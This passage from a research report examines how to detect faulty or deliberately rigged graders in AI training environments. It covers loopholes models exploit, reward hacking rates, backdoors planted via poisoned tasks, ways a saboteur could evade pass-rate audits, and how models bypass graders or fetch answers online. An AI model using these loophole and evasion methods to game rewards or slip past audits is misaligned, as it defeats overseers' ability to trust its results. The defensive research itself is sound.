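4. **Run flagged tasks again.** Apply the same rule to the new attempts alone, because the first set looked extreme partly by luck. In a batch of 1,000 sound tasks, chance would produce at most about 30 flags in the first round and about one that survives the second. Honest inversions will mostly survive, as will clear faults, but a fault with a 58% chance of a flag in each round has only about a 34% chance of passing both. Tasks that fail the second round should therefore move down the queue rather than leave it.

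5. **Review in order of suspicion.** Start with the tasks on which the weak group has the largest lead in the new attempts, and record how many faults the reviewers confirm. A falling rate of confirmed faults shows when further reviews are no longer worth their cost.

6. **Review some unflagged tasks at random.** This is the only way to learn how much the rule misses. If reviewers examine 100 unflagged tasks and find no faults, up to about 3% of the unflagged tasks could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

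## Whether a deliberately rigged grader shows in the profile

Almost all the evidence so far comes from graders with accidental flaws, but a saboteur can choose a fault to evade the detection method. No published experiment appears to have deliberately rigged a set of graders, run reference models on them and counted how many the pass-rate profiles exposed. Estimates of how well profiles detect deliberate rigging therefore rest on calculation and related experiments.

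*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds loopholes to command-line tasks and automatically records when an agent uses one, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* did for games. Researchers have used such tasks to measure how often models cheat. They could also test directly whether loopholes change the profile, by running weak and strong models on the same tasks with and without them.

How much a profile can show depends on what the attacker changed. A rigged grader may misjudge ordinary attempts, or it may judge them correctly but also reward some rare behavior. An attacker can also leave the grader sound and poison the task.

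### Graders that misjudge ordinary attempts

A rigged grader affects pass rates in the same way as an accidentally faulty one if it errs on the work that models normally submit. For example, Egashira and colleagues altered a grader to accept any output containing the word "Certainly". Suppose a weak model solves 20% of the problems and uses the word in half of its answers, while a strong model solves 50% and never uses it. The weak model passes 60% of the time (the 20% it solves, plus half of the remaining 80%) and the strong one 50%, so the task looks inverted. If the strong model uses the word equally often, it passes 75% of the time and the profile looks healthy.

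An attacker with access to the same models can check a grader's profile before delivering the grader. Keeping the panel's membership private, or changing it from batch to batch, makes this harder.

### Loopholes that reference models rarely find

A rigged grader is much harder to catch when its loophole rewards only a rare behavior. Suppose the reference models hit the loophole in 0.1% of their attempts, and the developer runs six models 64 times each, for 384 attempts. The probability that no attempt hits it is 0.999³⁸⁴, or 68%. There is a 26% chance of exactly one hit, which would raise one model's pass rate by at most 1.6 percentage points. That is small compared with chance variation, which is typically about 6 points for a model that passes half the time. With only eight attempts per model, the probability of no hits rises to 95%.

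The developer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one hit. At roughly $4 per attempt for long tasks, that would cost about $12,000 per task.

A single hit is easier to find on a task that no model can do honestly, because it is the only pass and a reviewer has just one transcript to read. If the panel passes the task half the time, the reviewer has to find that transcript among about 190 passes.

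Some loopholes are rarer still. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judge models that accept junk answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They sampled 174,760 responses from a small model on mathematics problems, and only 19 contained any of 14 kinds of junk known to fool such judges. At that rate, 384 attempts would contain no such junk 96% of the time. Very small rates are also hard to estimate because many different texts can exploit the same loophole, as EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* explains.

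Training gives a rare behavior far more chances to appear than a panel does. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs generated 256 responses per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 in total. A behavior that occurs in 0.1% of responses would appear about 77 times, even if training did not make it more common.

Lyu and colleagues predict which loophole a model will exploit first from what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × frequency of the behavior × share of such responses that the grader accepts

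The model naturally produced junk answers too rarely for exploitation to start, so the researchers made them more common by adding some to its fine-tuning data. In the 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit its judge, the first pattern it exploited always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false-accept rate in only 6. Testing a grader alone can therefore show which loopholes exist without showing which one a model will learn to exploit during training.

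In the main runs, no pattern took hold from a starting exposure below 1.92, which corresponds to the judge rewarding the pattern in about 0.75% of responses. A panel that hit a loophole at that rate would do so about three times in 384 attempts. Its transcripts would probably contain the evidence, although its overall pass rate would rise by less than one percentage point. But the runs were short, and the number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a loophole rewarded in 0.1% of responses might still be exploited after about seven times as many steps.

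The model in training may also have picked up a habit from its own fine-tuning data that makes it hit a loophole often, even if no reference model ever does. Lyu and colleagues therefore sampled the model they were about to train. About 4,000 responses, or 5% of one run's output, were enough to find every pattern that could be exploited first. This search needs a list of patterns to look for, which would not include a saboteur's secret keyword.

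How often a model cheats before training does not by itself determine how soon cheating will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where half of their attempts were cheating. Models reached that point earlier when they made more attempts per problem. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result, which compared loopholes within one run rather than whole runs. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) likewise argues that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on how well the reward specifies the task.

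A low initial cheating rate can rise sharply with training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two 7-billion-parameter models at first cheated on 3% and 4% of a separate set of programming problems. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in an environment with a loophole, they cheated on 38% and 41%.

Profiles also treat each task separately, so they miss connections between graders. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses 64 graders that each accept exactly one wrong answer, and varies how many accept the same one. This sharing can suppress or amplify reward hacking even though the false-accept rate stays fixed. A supplier who puts the same loophole in many tasks may therefore do more damage than any one profile suggests.

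### Shifting the ability scale

Developers usually learn which reference models are stronger from their results on a set of calibration tasks. An attacker who supplies many of those tasks can change the ranking. Suppose a strong model passes 60% of the honest tasks and 40% of the attacker's, while a weak model passes 30% of the honest tasks and 80% of the attacker's. If the attacker supplies more than 43% of the set, the weak model has the higher overall pass rate. The developer then ranks the weak model above the strong one, so the attacker's tasks look normal and the honest ones look inverted.

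An attacker needs far fewer tasks to reverse the order of two models of similar strength. If the honest gap is 2 points instead of 30, and the attacker's tasks still favor the weaker model by 40 points, those tasks need to make up only about 5% of the set. This is another reason to build a panel from models that differ widely in strength.

A correlation filter like the one Land and Bikel use works only if most tasks in the set are sound, as do the tests of Truong and colleagues. If most of the set is rigged in the same direction, the filter would remove the sound tasks.

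An attacker could also target a single reference model. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) studies how to alter multiple-choice questions so that one chosen model starts getting them wrong while the others still answer correctly. The answer key remains correct, so checking it would not reveal the attack.

The simplest protection is to calibrate on tasks from sources unconnected to the new batch. A developer who has to mix suppliers can rerank the models with one supplier left out at a time. If removing one supplier's tasks reverses the order of two models that otherwise seem far apart, those tasks need a review.

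Person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is given its overall ability, might also help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious on only some questions of a safety benchmark, and the statistic detected at least 80% of those runs while flagging 10% of normal models. The same calculation could show that a reference model does unexpectedly badly on one supplier's tasks, although the researchers did not test this.

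### A sound grader on a poisoned task

An attacker can compromise training without modifying the grader. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) reports implanting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The attack used about 200 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the training set, and left the grader unchanged. The models performed about as well on ordinary tasks as models trained on clean data, but their safety performance fell by 73% on average when the trigger was present.

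Testing such a grader with correct and incorrect answers would find nothing, because its verdicts are right. It is less clear whether pass rates would look odd. Guo and colleagues do not report pass rates from a panel of reference models, so what follows is inference.

If passing a poisoned task depended partly on a model's willingness to comply with a request that many models refuse, the profile would reflect willingness as well as ability. The two need not be correlated, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that strictness about refusals was nearly independent of truthfulness.

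| Panel | Could solve the task | Would comply | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, strict model | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Weak, permissive model | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Strong, permissive model | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Weak, strict model | 40% | 10% | 4% |

A panel of the first two models would show a 28-point inversion, while a panel of the last two would produce a healthy-looking profile. If every reference model refused, the task would simply look too hard.

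A developer might see a clear inversion and still not find the poisoned prompt. Excluding refusals and recalculating the pass rates makes sense for a legitimate security task, but here it would put the strong model back ahead and make the task seem sound. The refusals themselves are a better clue, because an ordinary mathematics or programming problem contains nothing to refuse.

Reading a random sample of prompts could also work. If 2% of the tasks are poisoned, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one, though the reader would still have to recognize it.

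### Trials that invite cheating

Developers can search for loopholes deliberately by running the reference models a second time and asking them to pass without doing the task. This gives each task a second profile, which shows how often each model succeeds by cheating. It can expose loopholes that ordinary attempts never use, like those in the four Terminal-Bench 3 tasks that agents could pass only by bypassing the grader.

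Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report an audit of this kind. Three leading models attempted 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks without access to the graders' code. They found ways to cheat on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A judge model decided which passes were cheating. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks it marked and found no false alarms.

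The share depends partly on the standard of proof. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the first release of this audit, came out in April and listed 331 tasks, or 18%, after a further round of trials and checks. Either figure is high enough that a loophole is only weak evidence that somebody put it there on purpose.

Models invited to cheat sometimes solve the problem honestly instead. On the tasks that Bercovich and colleagues tested more thoroughly, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 42% of the invited attempts, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A raw pass rate from these trials therefore mixes honest work with cheating, and someone has to separate the two. A judge model set to wrongly flag 5% of honest attempts caught 82% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 44% when it could see only the actions and their results.

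Zeng and colleagues also came closest to testing how repairing a grader changes ordinary profiles. They measured pass rates and successful cheating on 102 terminal tasks before and after an automated process repaired the graders.

| Model | Grader | Ordinary pass rate | Cheating, grader's code hidden | Cheating, grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 80.7% | 23.2% | 83.3% |
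| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Repaired | 79.1% | 8.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Original | 90.5% | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Repaired | 92.5% | 7.8% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs changed ordinary pass rates by no more than two points, while successful cheating without the grader's code fell by 15 to 58 points. An ordinary profile could hardly have distinguished the exploitable graders from the repaired ones. The researchers had chosen tasks that a weaker model could already solve, so loopholes had little room to raise pass rates. The difference might be larger on harder tasks.

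The last column is a reason to give the invited models the grader's code. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully on the original tasks in 23% of attempts without the code and 83% with it. A model is unlikely to guess a saboteur's secret keyword, but it may be able to read the keyword in a test script.

That does not help with a judge model, whose weaknesses are not written down in code. A developer can fuzz such a grader by submitting many generated inputs and looking for wrong verdicts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing graders before training and comparing lenient and strict versions of the same grader. Fuzzing could still miss wrong verdicts that occur only under a very specific condition.

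### Profiles repeated during training

A rare loophole becomes easier to see once the model in training starts to use it. A developer can therefore compare results throughout the run with the model's earlier attempts.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, did this while training a model with 120 billion parameters in 147 environments. They had audited the environments before training and then repeated the process every one to three days. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and used four kinds of check:

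- **Impossible results:** sessions with more than one final result, for example, or a reward that was not a finite number.
- **Failures:** sessions lost because the environment or its infrastructure broke.
- **Signs of cheating:** attempts to read the grader's files, or feedback that contained the answer.
- **Unusual scores:** many sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment.

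The researchers confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the run, they made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories for the environments.

Some faults were visible in the distribution of scores but would have been hard to find in the average. In one environment, the model had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 28.74 points, 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly that score. In another environment, a compiler that used a table of stored answers scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

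Zarov and colleagues call the model in training the most thorough auditor, because many kinds of fault first appeared in its attempts rather than in code review. Tens of thousands of sessions can reveal a loophole that a few hundred panel attempts would miss. But by the time the loophole is found, the model may already have learned from the rewards. Closing one loophole often led the model to another. After the researchers removed solutions from some tasks' version history, the model retrieved them from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

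Clusters of identical scores are useful only when a grader gives partial credit. With a pass/fail grader, the developer would have to look for a sudden jump in a task's pass rate, which could also mean that the model has learned the task. The developer still needs an independent check of correctness. In a language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, the grader's reward rose while true correctness fell, and a correction based on audited responses reversed the trend.

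### Auditing tasks with few passes first

Independent checks are expensive, so it matters which passes a developer audits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, recommend starting with groups of attempts in which very few passed. Their reason comes from how GRPO calculates advantages. If k of K attempts pass and the rest receive the same failing score, each pass has an advantage of

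√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

In a group of 16 attempts, a lone pass has an advantage of 3.75. If eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.97, and if fifteen pass, 0.25. A false accept therefore affects training most when almost every other attempt in the group failed. This fits Lyu and colleagues' results, in which models learned to exploit the judge only on hard problems.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems with a loophole in the grader. They began with a model that cheated in 24% of its attempts. At each step, they ran a stronger set of tests on whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until they had checked about a third of all passes. They scored the cheating attempts they caught well below ordinary failures.

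With targeted audits, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers audited groups in random order with the same penalty and budget rule, the model still cheated in 36–52% of attempts near the end. The targeted audits also used about half as many checks, because there were fewer passes to audit as cheating declined.

The size of the penalty also mattered. When a caught cheat received only the normal failing score, auditing low-pass groups first worked no better than auditing random ones. In a group where every pass is a cheat, a normal failing score makes all the rewards equal, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the cheating.

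When a panel of reference models almost always fails a task, the few passes are worth reading, because a rare loophole may be responsible for one of them even if the profile looks like that of a hard task. In training, the method depends on a stronger check that the attacker did not supply. If the same supplier rigged both graders to accept the same behavior, the audit would confirm the false accept.

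### Extra changes that no score reveals

Some errors leave every profile unchanged, however often the developer measures it. For example, a model can complete the requested work and also do something nobody asked for. If the grader checks only the requested work, the model receives the same score with or without the extra action.

In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested graders for two sets of office and app tasks. One AppWorld task asks an agent to request money from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so a coworker received two requests for the same debt, and the grader still passed the run.

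Across 48 AppWorld tasks, Abrich confirmed six cases in which the grader accepted a duplicate like this. In WorkArena, agents fill in business forms. When the WorkArena grader checked once after submission, it passed all 36 completed runs in which Abrich had also filled in a field outside the task. Both graders did well on missing or incorrect work. The AppWorld grader rejected all 168 such runs, and the WorkArena grader rejected 84 of 93. In the nine it passed, the omission did no harm.

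Abrich wrote these edits after reading the graders' code, so the counts do not measure how common such errors are. But agents do make similar mistakes. In 29 failed runs from AppWorld's own baseline results, the agent made the same payment request twice.

The score is the same with or without the extra change, so the pass rate does not depend on how often a model makes it. Repeating the profile during training would not help either, because the reward neither encourages nor discourages the change. A saboteur who wanted a model to remain careless about side effects could leave out the check for them.

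The error is visible in the application's saved data. Abrich counted the changes each AppWorld run made to the database, compared the counts with those from a correct run, and then, for each affected kind of task, added one check on the number of new records. The revised graders rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.
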